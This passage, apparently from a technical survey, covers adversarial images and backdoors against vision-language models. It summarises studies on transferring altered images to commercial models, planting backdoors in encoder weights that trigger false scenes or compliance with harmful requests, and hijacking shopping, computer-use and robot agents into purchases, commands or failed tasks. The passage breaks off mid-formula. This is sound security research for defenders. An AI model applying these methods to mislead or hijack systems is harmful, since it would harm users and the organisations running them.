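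With the same 512 words, matching the models by how their vectors affect the answer worked 80% of the time, compared with 41% for matching them by their activations for captioned images. This is consistent with the projector experiment, where the similarity of the activations did not predict whether an edit would transfer.

The result is of limited use to an outsider, because fitting the rotation required the full weights of Qwen3-VL, and anyone who has those can calculate the model's own directions, which work better. The test also used only 12 kinds of object. Rotating GloVe, an old and simple set of word vectors, changed the answer 51% of the time, so over half of the effect requires little more than information about which words are related.

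Translated directions can work across very different model sizes within one family. *VERS* (2026) translated a direction from a Qwen3 language model with 1.7 billion parameters to larger ones with up to 235 billion. The direction shortens reasoning and reduces expressions of doubt, and it worked at every size tested after the researchers tuned its strength for each model. A tool that explains the small model's activations transferred much less well, and its reconstructions kept 33 to 39% of the variance instead of 63%. Such a tool is harder to transfer because it interprets the whole activation and so needs almost all directions to translate well, whereas an edit needs only one.

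### Reusing a sparse autoencoder

Labeling an SAE's features takes so much work that people will want to keep the SAE when a model changes. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on CLIP's final image vectors, fine-tuned CLIP to classify ImageNet photographs, and applied the original SAE to the fine-tuned model's vectors.

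| Version of CLIP | CKA with the original | Variance the SAE leaves unexplained | Features kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 22% | 100% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.40 | 128% | 19% |
| Average of original and fine-tuned weights | 0.83 | 65% | 43% |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty for changing the vectors | 1.00 | 23% | 67% |

After ordinary fine-tuning the SAE is useless, since a reconstruction figure above 100% is worse than no reconstruction. In the last row, CKA and reconstruction were almost unchanged but a third of the features weren't kept, so relying on one measure can be misleading. Some of that loss may be minor, because a small change can replace the weakest active units in a TopK SAE with others.

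Lighter adaptation does less damage. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) studied methods that adapt CLIP by adding learned prompts. The activations of the SAE's concepts changed only slightly, and concepts already present in the original model explained most of the improvement. Compression can also do little damage. According to *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), when a careful method removed half the weights of a small Gemma 3 language model, the variance its existing SAE left unexplained rose from 1.1% to 2.4%. A cruder method raised it to 7.7%.

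How much the patch vectors change is more relevant to LLaVA-style models. *ALPS* (2026) measured this in encoders after further training. The average cosine similarity between old and new patch vectors was 0.77 for CLIP and 0.81 for SigLIP 2, or 0.71 and 0.72 after standardising the vectors. With a learning rate about a third as high, SigLIP 2's figures rose to 0.88 and 0.81. A direction from the original encoder would probably keep much of its effect at these similarities, though *ALPS* didn't test any edits.

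Swapping the encoders is another way to test compatibility. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) put several retrained versions of CLIP into LLaVA-1.5 with the projector and language model frozen. One version left the average benchmark score almost unchanged, and two others lowered it by about 1%. The old projector could evidently still use the new vectors, so their layout can't have changed much. Joint training with a language model, as in InternVL3, may change an encoder far more.

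An SAE's directions may still work on a new model even if the SAE itself fails there. If a direction still has the right meaning, a researcher can add it to the new model's vectors without running the SAE. Clamping and multiplying are riskier because they also need the unit's current activation, which the old SAE may now get wrong.

For entirely different encoders, an alternative is to train one SAE for all of them. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) learns a single set of concepts for several vision models, with a separate decoder for each. Each unit then has one direction in each model, so no rotation is needed. *SPARC* (2025) does something similar for encoders that include CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2. It found that putting more weight on reconstructing one model's activations from another's helped up to a point, after which it only made each model's reconstruction of its own activations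 worse. Both methods require activations from every model at the start, so they don't help with reusing an SAE already trained on one encoder.

### Using a text SAE on images

A labelled SAE often already exists for the text-only model that a vision-language model was built on. In a work-in-progress post on the Alignment Forum, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues applied an SAE for the language model Gemma-2B to the image positions of a LLaVA model built on it. At layer 10, a feature for underwater animals and marine research was among the most active for 88 of 100 dolphin pictures. At the first layer, the most common feature for dolphins was about cooking recipes and server deployment. Pictures of clouds activated features for celestial glory and, less often, cloud computing.

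A linear classifier trained on the features nearly matched the vision encoder's performance at sorting pictures into 100 classes. This is weaker evidence than the dolphin example, because a classifier can succeed even if every feature's label is wrong. The post also tested only whether the features describe images, and didn't use them for steering.

Kravets and colleagues did steer with a text SAE, but only after training the projector with an extra penalty for producing visual vectors that the text SAE reconstructs poorly. The share of active features that matched something in the picture more than tripled on average. Steering also worked better than with SAEs on the vision encoder, by 35% for removing objects from the model's descriptions and 47% for replacing them. Without the penalty, the visual vectors fit the text SAE in later layers of Gemma but not in Llama-3.1-8B, so a text SAE that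 works on images in one model family may fail in another. The penalty slightly lowered benchmark scores for the smallest model and had mixed effects on larger ones.

### Will larger models make reuse easier?

Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models become more alike as they grow, whatever kind of data they train on. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes the idea as convergence towards "a shared statistical model of reality". Gupta and colleagues speculate that, if the idea is right, one activation attack might eventually work on every model.

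That doesn't follow from the hypothesis alone. The usual evidence for it comes from comparing which inputs each model treats as similar, and a rotation leaves those similarities unchanged. Two models could agree perfectly by this measure and still have a transfer ratio of 0.025. Convergence would make it easier to fit a translation between the models, but an edit would still need one.

The evidence for convergence is also mixed. Murphy and Brostow found that the word directions of different language-model families had an average CKA of 0.78 in late layers, well above the 0.64 they got from the models' output vocabularies alone. Agreement rose with model size up to about a billion parameters, then levelled off. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that the reported trend for stronger language models to align better with vision models weakens for recent models. It concludes that language and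 vision models share coarse meanings, not representations. For a picture of a car, for example, a vision model may retrieve another car in the same pose, while a language model retrieves a caption about the same make in any pose. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) summarises an objection from *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some of the apparent agreement may be chance correlation, which becomes more likely as the space of possible correlations grows.

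*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) has the most relevant result for editing. It found that models agree well on which samples are related, but much less on how far apart the samples are. A rotation preserves all distances, so if the distances differ between two models, no rotation can translate every direction exactly. A rotation may still be good enough for common objects, as it was for Murphy and Brostow, but there is less reason to expect it to work for fine distinctions such as dog breeds.

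### A check before reusing an edit

The first step is to compare the two models' encoder files. If the weights, the edited layer and the image preprocessing are identical, the edit will change the encoder's output in exactly the same way, and only its effect on the answer needs testing. Encoders with the same name can have different weights, because a developer may have trained one further.

If the weights differ, a short test can show whether the direction still means the same thing:

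1. Collect about a hundred images with the concept and a hundred similar ones without it, and run them through both encoders.
2. Calculate the difference of means in each encoder, which gives each model's own direction for the concept.
3. If the widths match, measure the cosine between the new model's direction and the edit. For unrelated directions it would typically be around 0.025 in 1,024 dimensions. No study has established how high it must be for an edit to work, but a value near chance means that the edit needs translating.
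4. If necessary, fit a rotation on other images, apply it to the edit and measure the cosine again.
5. Try the edit on held-out photographs at several strengths, next to a random direction of the same size and the new model's own direction from step 2.

The last comparison is often enough to decide whether to reuse an edit. If the new model's own direction works as well as the translated edit, there is no reason to reuse the old one. Translation is useful mainly when the original direction came from an SAE that took a lot of compute to train, or when good example images of the concept are hard to find.

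## How well altered images work on models that cannot be inspected

GPT, Claude and Gemini models run on their developers' servers, so an outsider usually can't identify or download their encoders. An attacker has to prepare an image on surrogates, which are open encoders that stand in for the hidden one, and hope that the effect carries over. Zhao and colleagues tried this with AttackVLM in 2023 and barely affected LLaVA's answers. Newer attacks often make commercial models describe a scene that isn't there, although the reported success rates depend heavily on how each study defines success.

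### Two conditions for transfer

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, set out two conditions that such an attack has to meet. Suppose the attacker chooses a pixel change d using only a surrogate encoder, and the target consists of an encoder E, a projector P and a language model L. Then:

1. The change must carry over to the target's encoder, so that E(x + d) differs from E(x).
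2. The difference must survive the projector and the language model, so that L(P(E(x + d)), q) is a different answer.

An attacker who wants a particular answer also needs both changes to go in the right direction.

Either condition can fail. The images that Mei and colleagues prepared using Qwen-VL's encoder did not change LLaVA's captions, most likely because LLaVA's encoder hardly reacted to them. In the coconut experiment, Qwen2.5-VL's own encoder shifted towards "coconut", but the model still usually described the original picture.

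Zhang and colleagues argue that altered images transfer poorly between models because the models rely on different parts of an image. They ranked the patches of each image by their importance to a model and took the top 20% from each of two models. To measure overlap, they divided the number of patches the two sets shared by the number that appeared in at least one set. Two random sets of this size would score about 0.04 / 0.36 = 0.11.

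| Rankings compared | Overlap of top patches | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP and large CLIP | 0.156 | 0.157 |
| SigLIP and smaller CLIP | 0.095 | −0.067 |
| LLaVA-1.5 and large CLIP | 0.112 | 0.032 |
| LLaVA-1.5 and smaller CLIP | 0.109 | 0.024 |
| SigLIP and caption-based ranking | 0.164 | 0.206 |
| LLaVA-1.5 and caption-based ranking | 0.223 | 0.325 |

LLaVA's top patches overlap with CLIP's no more than expected by chance. The caption-based ranking does better. It comes from a tool called Grad-ECLIP, which scores each patch by how much it contributes to CLIP's match between the image and a written caption. Covering the top-ranked patches removed more keywords from the models' captions than covering the same number of random patches.

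This is good evidence that the rankings differ, but weaker evidence that the difference prevents transfer. The large CLIP model is the kind of encoder LLaVA-1.5 uses, and attacks on that encoder reliably ruin LLaVA's answers despite the chance-level overlap. CLIP's attention may mostly reflect what goes into its CLS token, which LLaVA discards. Two encoders can also represent the same objects while weighting patches differently.

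Zhang and colleagues used this finding to build an attack that concentrates the pixel changes on the regions that match the caption. The attack is meant only to make the model's description wrong. With one CLIP surrogate, it succeeded on 55.4% of images for LLaVA, 39.0% for Qwen2.5-VL and 41.2% for InternVL3, about 8 to 10 points more than VT-Attack. With three CLIP surrogates and varied versions of each image, it succeeded on 80.0% for GPT-4o, 66.8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 81.7% for GPT-5.4. VT-Attack with the same additions reached 64.3%, 58.5% and 63.7%.

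Part of this advantage may come from a looser limit. This method applies the 8/255 budget as an average over the picture, so some pixels can change by more. If the ranking marked only one quarter of the picture, and marked it evenly, the pixels there could change by about 27/255.

### Making a commercial model describe a chosen scene

Most of the strongest attacks that try to make a model give a chosen description build on M-Attack (2025). M-Attack matches random crops of the altered image to the target picture on several surrogates at once, so the change depends less on any one encoder or on exact positions. FOA-Attack also matches groups of patches, M-Attack-v2 makes the optimization more stable by using many crops, and MPCAttack combines surrogates trained in different ways.

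IAU-FOA is one of the latest methods in this line, presented by Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. It varies the image's brightness and colour during preparation, and gives less weight to parts of either picture that have no good match in the other. Jia and colleagues tested it on five commercial models in August 2026.

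| Model | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| Average | 41.7% | 45.2% | 66.7% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 pairs of photographs. In each pair, one photograph was altered to make the model describe the other, the target. The perturbation budget was 16/255. An attempt counted as a success if GPT-4o rated the similarity between the model's descriptions of the altered image and the target at least 0.5 out of 1.

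Newer models aren't consistently harder to fool. With the same method and pairs, the success rate was 67.2% on GPT-5.4 and 69.6% on GPT-5.5, somewhat higher than on the GPT-5.6 models. The rate fell from 82.2% on Claude Opus 4.8 to 75.6% on Opus 5, but rose from 77.6% on Gemini 3.5 Flash to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. Assuming that a later model is either safe or equally exposed would be unwise without testing it.

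The overall level of success looks reliable because other studies get similar results with the same attacks. Jia and colleagues found that M-Attack-v2 succeeded on GPT-5.4 in 38.3% of cases. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports 36.9%, and *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports 37.9%. The first two studies share an author, but the third has no authors in common with either.

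Results on small samples deserve more caution. IAU-FOA averaged 85.5% across six commercial models on the 100 pairs that Jia and colleagues used to compare versions of their method, but 75.0% on the same models across all 1,000 pairs. They also chose the method's settings on a sample of 100 pairs, which may have inflated the score on the smaller test.

Attacks on hidden encoders need larger pixel changes than attacks on known ones. Yuan and colleagues varied the pixel-change limit for their method, FRA-Attack, and averaged the results over GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

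| Budget | Average success |
|---|---|
| 4/255 | 4.0% |
| 8/255 | 28.3% |
| 16/255 | 60.0% |
| 32/255 | 80.0% |

With access to the target's encoder and projector, TokRA replaced over a third of scenes at 4/255, even though its criterion for success was stricter. Small changes are therefore almost useless when the attacker doesn't know the encoder, but larger ones still work. All of these tests of chosen descriptions used images of 224 by 224 pixels, so they don't show how well the attacks would work on full-size photographs.

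An attacker doesn't need to query the target model beforehand. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) covered parts of each image and used the resulting changes in a model's answers to decide where to alter the pixels. The answers came from either an open model or the target itself, with 121 queries per image. Querying the target instead of the open model raised the attack's success rate from 93% to 97% on GPT-5, from 81% to 85% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 64% to 70% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With 100 images per model, these gains are within sampling error.

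### How the criterion changes the result

The 97% rate on GPT-5 is based on a lenient threshold, a similarity of at least 0.3. The rate fell to 69% when Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy required 0.5, and to 28% when they required 0.8. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates at the same three thresholds were 70%, 31% and 7%.

In the usual test, the target model describes the altered image and the target picture separately, and GPT-4o scores how similar the two descriptions are. According to the scoring instructions printed by Wang and colleagues, scores from 0.3 to 0.5 mean "related but not highly similar", and scores from 0.5 to 0.7 mean the same subject from a different perspective or with details missing. Descriptions must be highly related as well as about the same subject to score 0.8 or higher. The success rates of their method, PRAF-Attack, fall steeply as the score required for success rises.

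| Model | At least 0.5 | At least 0.6 | At least 0.7 | At least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 81.4% | 73.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.8% | 40.8% | 31.8% | 17.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 81.3% | 58.1% | 49.0% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 70.2% | 50.5% | 41.3% | 25.5% |
| Claude 4.6 | 69.2% | 51.4% | 41.9% | 25.0% |
| Claude 4.7 | 76.5% | 60.0% | 49.6% | 30.7% |

The threshold also affects comparisons between models. At 0.5, the attack succeeds about one and a half times as often on GPT-4o as on GPT-5.4, but at 0.8 it succeeds three times as often.

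The right threshold depends on the harm. Changing the main subject of the description may be enough to mislead a system that sorts pictures by topic, but producing a false report of an event requires changing the details too. A strict threshold can also reject real successes, because two accurate descriptions of the same picture may score below 0.8. Comparing two separate descriptions of the unaltered target picture would give a useful benchmark, since no attack could be expected to score higher.

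People seem to accept fairly loose matches. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy had three annotators judge 300 responses without seeing the automatic decisions. The majority accepted 77.7% of the responses, while GPT-4o accepted 79.3% at the 0.3 threshold, and the majority and GPT-4o agreed on 93.7% of cases. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, people accepted 62%, twice the 31% that passed the 0.5 threshold in the closely related version that queries the target. However, the annotators judged only whether a response matched the target picture, not whether the original scene had disappeared.

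The automatic judge can also miss traces of the original image. Its instructions call for a high score even if one description contains extra information, as long as the two don't contradict each other, so a description that mentions both the original dog and the target's clock tower could pass. TokRA's test was stricter on this point, because the model also had to deny that the original object was present. Short descriptions can also leave out these traces. Jia and colleagues limited descriptions to 25 words and Wang and colleagues to 20, which leaves little room for anything except the main subject.

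Counting keywords gives a better idea of how much of the target scene a model describes. The attacks appear to transfer a subject much more often than a whole scene. Yuan and colleagues extracted up to three nouns from the description of each target picture and looked for them, or their synonyms, in the model's description of the altered image. At least one noun appeared in 73% of GPT-5.4's descriptions, but all of them appeared in only 20%. The figures were 92% and 28% for Claude Opus 4.6, and 83% and 21% for Gemini 3 Flash.

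The judge can also give high scores when an attack has done nothing. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, four older attacks succeeded on 0 to 2% of images for almost every model, but on 9 to 16% for the open model Gemma-3-27B. At the 0.3 threshold, their success on Gemma was 54 to 68%. Gemma's descriptions probably resemble each other whatever the picture shows, since it is unlikely that four attacks that fail on almost every other model would all work on this one. Running the unaltered photographs through the same test would show how many "successes" occur without an attack.

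Results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 also conflict. At the 0.3 threshold, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report that M-Attack succeeded on 9% of images, while Yuan and colleagues report 77.0%. The studies used different surrogates, and the 9% comes from only 100 images, but neither difference obviously explains a gap this large. At the stricter 0.5 threshold, Jia and colleagues got 42.5% and Yuan and colleagues got 42.1%, so the 9% is probably the outlier. This matters because Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy treat Claude as the most resistant of their three targets, and their method's largest advantage over earlier attacks is on that model.

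### Why false scenes transfer when overridden refusals mostly don't

These results seem to conflict with those of Schaeffer and colleagues, whose images for overriding refusals did not transfer to other models. A possible explanation is that models treat ordinary visual features similarly but differ in how they treat the unusual features that an attack on refusals may need. Any encoder trained on photographs and captions has to distinguish a dog from a clock tower, so a pixel change that makes several encoders produce clock-tower features will probably affect others similarly.

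If this is right, the choice of language model should matter little for a false scene. Consistent with this, Jia and colleagues prepared their images by matching visual features, without using any language model's answers, and the images still worked on 67 to 91% of pairs for each of 12 open and commercial models. Extra reasoning should also make little difference, because the model reasons from visual information that the attack has already changed. Yuan and colleagues found that turning on a reasoning mode changed the attack's success rate from 44.5% to 46.1% on GPT-5.4, from 76.8% to 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6 and from 50.8% to 51.0% on Gemini 3 Flash.

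If encoders share the relevant features, preparing an image on several of them should help separate those features from the quirks of any one encoder. When Yuan and colleagues used one surrogate instead of three, their success rate fell from 43% to 6% on GPT-5.4, from 82% to 23% on Claude Opus 4.6 and from 55% to 14% on Gemini 3 Flash. Schaeffer and colleagues prepared images on eight models at once, but the images still didn't work on other models, as one would expect if the models had no weakness in common.

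Other attempts to reduce dependence on one encoder give more mixed results. Varying brightness and colour raised IAU-FOA's average from 67.5% to 85.5% on the 100-pair sample. FRA-Attack filters out the finest-grained part of each pixel adjustment, which Yuan and colleagues consider specific to the surrogate. This raised success from 39.0% to 44.5% on GPT-5.4 and from 72.7% to 76.8% on Claude Opus 4.6, but lowered it from 53.1% to 50.8% on Gemini 3 Flash.

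The explanation also needs refining, because the images prepared with one surrogate transferred badly even though they aimed at a false scene and involved no language model. Transfer seems to depend on whether the change relies on features that many models share or on peculiarities of the models used to prepare it. A change fitted to one language model or one encoder relies on such peculiarities. Cui and colleagues report exceptions, so this can't be an absolute rule.

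The gap could also be partly due to one goal being harder than the other. A false scene only has to change one description and can pass with a similarity of 0.5, while overriding refusals for many different requests is harder even without transfer.

A fairer comparison would keep the goal the same and change only how the images are prepared. Researchers could prepare two sets of images aimed at the same false scenes, with equal budgets, one by matching features in several encoders and the other by optimising the final answers of several complete models. If the second set transferred much worse, the likely cause would be fitting the change to language models. If both sets transferred equally well, the difficulty would lie in overriding refusals. The whole-model attack that did worse than TokRA hints at the first outcome, but that test didn't involve transfer between models.

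## Routes of attack in deployed systems

Unlike an outsider, the company that runs a system can usually find out which encoder it contains. Someone who has to judge how exposed that system is can learn most of what they need from five questions, in this order:

1. Who made the encoder? Anyone who handled the file before the developer downloaded it could have planted a behaviour in it.
2. Is it public? If so, attackers can prepare altered images on their own computers without sending the system a single query.
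3. Did the developer change it in training? If so, an attacker's public copy is only an approximation of it.
4. Who can supply images? An inspection system in a factory may only receive pictures from its own cameras. A shopping agent receives pictures from every merchant on the site.
5. What can the answer set in motion? A false caption misleads a reader, while the same mistake in an agent can buy something, run a command or move a robot's arm.

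Using a public encoder poses much less risk if nobody outside the organisation can get an image into the system. Even a backdoor works only if someone supplies an image containing the trigger.

### One encoder in many products

Training an encoder is expensive, so developers reuse the same few. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, point out that many also freeze the encoder to avoid damaging it. LLaVA-1.5 uses a frozen CLIP encoder, and MiniGPT-4 uses a frozen EVA encoder. A weakness in either encoder is present in every product that uses it, and a fix by one developer doesn't protect the others' products.

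How much a shared encoder helps an attacker depends on the goal. It was enough for VEAttack to ruin captions, but usually not enough for images meant to override refusals.

In a web agent, a vision-language model looks at screenshots and chooses what to click in a browser. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, altered one picture on a page so that the agent would click on it. Pictures prepared on one model worked in 81 to 94% of cases on close relatives, which largely share vision encoders and image preprocessing, but in only 4.5 to 23.8% of cases on models from other families.

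Closely related models share much more than an encoder, so the high figures may not be due to the encoder alone. Pictures prepared on LLaVA-1.5 worked only 23.8% of the time on OpenFlamingo, which also uses a CLIP encoder. Han and colleagues optimised their pictures through the whole model, so the changes were probably fitted to the language model as well. A shared encoder may be enough for an attack to spoil the descriptions that many models give, but there is little evidence that it is enough to make them produce a particular click.

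### A backdoor in the encoder file

Tampering with the encoder file gives an attacker more control. In an attack they call BadVision, Liu and Zhang changed an encoder's weights so that any image with a barely visible trigger would produce nearly the same features as one chosen picture, while images without the trigger would keep roughly their normal features. They needed the original encoder and 5,000 ordinary photographs, but no knowledge of the language model.

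They then tested the changed encoders in LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 on 10,000 images from five collections. An attempt counted as a success if the caption mentioned the main subject of the chosen picture, such as a cat lying on a carpet. The success rate was 100% for LLaVA-1.5 and 98 to 99% for MiniGPT-4. In one example, LLaVA described a photograph of a bus as a painting in a museum, possibly the Mona Lisa. The language model itself worked normally. It received the features of a painting and described one, so it could also answer follow-up questions consistently.

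Without the trigger, LLaVA's scores on eight benchmarks fell by an average of only 1.4 points. A developer who checked the encoder on ordinary benchmarks would probably notice nothing wrong, and a detector designed to find tampered encoders also missed the change. The encoder worked just as well in the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA without further preparation, which is unsurprising because both sizes use the same encoder.

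Most of this control comes from changing the encoder's weights. Liu and Zhang tested an attack that left the weights unchanged and searched for one pixel pattern that would work on every image, with the same limit of 8/255. This attack succeeded on 10 to 53% of images for LLaVA, depending on the dataset, and on at most 3% for MiniGPT-4.

Both models keep their encoders frozen, so these results don't show whether the backdoor would survive joint training with a language model. The backdoor's reliability also depends on the trigger. When *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of such attacks, repeated BadVision with the standard trigger it used for every method, the success rate was only 52.7%.

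The same benchmark compared backdoors made by training only the encoder, only the language model or the whole of LLaVA-1.5. In each case, 5% of the training examples paired the trigger with the planted behaviour. The table shows how often the trigger then produced that behaviour.

| Planted behaviour | Encoder trained | Language model trained | Whole system trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a fixed refusal | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
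| Adds chosen text to a normal answer | 86.8% | 91.6% | 100.0% |
| Complies with harmful requests | 97.1% | 97.1% | 99.7% |
| Replaces one concept with another | 41.4% | 64.0% | 77.1% |
| Describes a chosen false scene | 85.6% | 45.7% | 98.4% |

Attacking the encoder works much better than attacking the language model for planting a false scene, but worse for swapping a single concept without changing the rest of the answer. This fits the earlier steering results, where replacing an object cleanly was also hard.

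The first two rows are more surprising because changing the encoder's weights alone could make the model produce wording the attacker chose, which encoder-only image attacks could not do. This was possible because the training used the language model's answers. The encoder probably learned to output vectors that act like a soft prompt whenever the trigger appears. Someone who tampers with a public encoder without knowing which language model will use it couldn't train it this way, so false scenes are the more realistic concern for that route.

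A model with a clean encoder may still have a backdoor that images can activate. *Under the Skin* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how someone who knows the model's weights and the trigger for a backdoor planted through text may be able to activate it with an image.

Speech models often have the same three-part layout, with an audio encoder, a connector and a language model. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) offers a useful method for isolating the encoder's role in a backdoor. It plants a backdoor by training the whole system on corrupted data, with separate runs for transcription and for predicting the speaker's gender, age or emotion. It then varies the parts one by one, training each on clean or corrupted data, or freezing it in its clean or attacked state. Vision studies could use the same design, because training only the encoder shows that it can hold a backdoor but not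 where a backdoor would form if every part were trained.

### What each kind of access allows

The next table orders the routes by the access they need. The percentages show what each route can do, but they come from different tests and can't be used to rank the routes.

| Access | Possible control | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Can supply images, but doesn't know the encoder | A false description, usually with larger pixel changes | Jia and colleagues: 56 to 81% on five commercial models at 16/255, with a fairly loose test of similarity |
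| Can supply images and has the encoder and projector | A wrong description almost every time, and often a chosen scene | TokRA: complete replacement of 38% of scenes at 4/255 and 64% at 8/255 |
| Can supply images and has the whole model | Exact wording, or a chosen action by an agent | Bailey and colleagues: a fixed sentence in 94% of cases at 4/255 |
| Can change the encoder file, but doesn't know the language model | A chosen false scene whenever the trigger appears | Liu and Zhang: 98 to 100% on two models with frozen encoders |
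| Can train the encoder inside the finished model | Refusals, added text and compliance with harmful requests, as well as false scenes | *BackdoorVLM*: 86 to 100% for these four behaviours |
| Controls the running software | A change to how the model interprets every image | Gavrikov and colleagues: 97 to 99% for choosing the foreground or background object |

An assessor should start with the lowest row that an outsider could realistically reach. For a company that downloads an unofficial copy of an encoder, that may be the fourth row, even if nobody can access its servers.

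### Shopping agents

The agent tests described below took place under controlled conditions. Han and colleagues ran agents on real websites but swapped in the altered picture only in their own browser, so no other visitor received it. The other experiments with shopping and computer-use agents used sandboxes or isolated machines. These studies report no attacks on real users, and their success rates don't measure how often people attempt such attacks.

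*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (Qian and Kang, 2026) tested whether an altered product photograph could make a shopping agent ignore a price limit. Each of the 200 test pages offered an expensive item and a cheap one. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, an agent built on Qwen-VL chose the expensive item 4% of the time with normal photographs, 7% with random noise and 82% with the altered photograph.

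The study's reference rate of 82% is for CLIP. The rate was lower with other encoders, at 52% for EVA-CLIP, 45% for SigLIP and 39% for InternViT. Qian and Kang describe this comparison as preliminary.

Even the lower figures may overstate the attacker's control. With only two items on the page, an agent that could no longer compare prices and guessed instead would choose the expensive one about half the time. Rates of 39 to 52% could therefore come from confusion rather than a push towards one item. So could the 35 to 41% that the study reports for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now old models. Testing on pages with ten items would help settle this, because guessing would then pick the attacker's item only 10% of the time.

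Reaching 82% required optimising both the encoder's features and the agent's final choice, so this figure isn't a result for the encoder alone either. Optimising only the features gave 39%, and optimising only the final choice gave 45%.

Han and colleagues provide stronger evidence that a picture can control a purchase. They used 2,250 tasks in which the agent had chosen a different item without the attack, and counted a success only if the browser clicked on the attacker's item. The average success rate was 91.9% across four agent set-ups, compared with 17.4% for the best earlier method. One of the agents, SeeAct, then completed the purchase, booking or choice of provider in 86.9% of its tasks.

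The agent also rarely chose the altered item when it was irrelevant to the request (1.8 to 3.0% of the time), so the picture didn't attract clicks regardless of what the user wanted. The attack was weaker on home-services sites, where the pictures are smaller and users often ask for qualities that a photograph can't show, such as experience with children. It required the agent's code and the model's weights, so open-source agents are at the greatest risk.

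### Computer-use agents

A computer-use agent can open programs and type commands, so a successful attack can do more than change a purchase. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) put an altered image on web pages that agents visited while doing harmless tasks. The image was meant to make the agent run a command, such as one to copy a private key, delete a folder or stop a service.

Across 600 cases, the model wrote the intended command in 84.5%, the agent's software accepted it as an action in 47.0%, and the computer changed in the intended way in 20.3%. Results differed widely between models.

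| Model | Writes the command | Software accepts the action | Computer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |

UI-TARS wrote the command every time but never carried it out, so a test based only on the model's text would badly overstate the immediate harm. This does not make UI-TARS safe. Liu and colleagues attribute many of its failures to misplaced clicks and losing track of the task, so an agent that was better at using a computer might have carried out the command.

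In one successful case, the agent opened a terminal, copied the target file and then returned to the user's task. A user who checked only whether the task was done could easily have missed the attack.

In one control experiment, moving the image stopped the attack from working, which is a serious practical weakness. The attack produced the intended text in 11 of 12 attempts with the image in its original position, but in none of 96 attempts at eight other positions. The image was also large, at 700 by 500 pixels, and its colour values could change by about 32/255. The researchers used each model's full weights to prepare a separate image for it, so the results show what an attacker can do through a picture, but not through the encoder alone.

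### Robots

The best evidence for an attack through the encoder comes from robots. A vision-language-action model works much like a vision-language model but outputs movements instead of an answer. In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) placed a small patch in the robot camera's view to disrupt the visual features. They needed the weights that turn images and words into the language model's input vectors, but not the rest of the language model.

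The tests covered three models on simulated tasks such as moving objects. The patch measured 50 by 50 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, about 5% of its area. The table gives the average failure rate across four sets of tasks.

| Model | No patch | Random patch | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.3% | 46.7% | 100.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8% | 14.3% | 64.8% |
| π0 | 14.7% | 19.4% | 46.1% |

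The random patch is an important control because any patch can distract the model or cover something it needs to see. For OpenVLA, the random patch accounts for more than a quarter of the increase in failures, but the adversarial patch caused far more failures than the random one in every model.

Two earlier attacks that used all of OpenVLA's weights each made an average of 97.4% of tasks fail. Knowing the language model's weights therefore gave the attacker no advantage here.

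OpenVLA-OFT and π0 also receive images from a camera on the robot's wrist. Xu and colleagues suggest that this extra view may help these models resist the patch, although the attack targeted both cameras and the models differ in other ways. Testing the same model with and without the wrist camera would show how much the camera helps. Xu and colleagues also noticed that the patches looked somewhat like robot arms, and suspect that the encoders rely too much on the arm's appearance because the arm is in nearly every training image.

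These patches were made separately for each model. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, instead prepared patches on one model's visual features and report that they also worked on unseen models, including in tests with physical robots. As an explanation, they show that a linear map from one model's features accounts for about 65% of the variation in another's. If A is that map, Δz the change a patch causes in the first model's features and Δg the change in the second's, then

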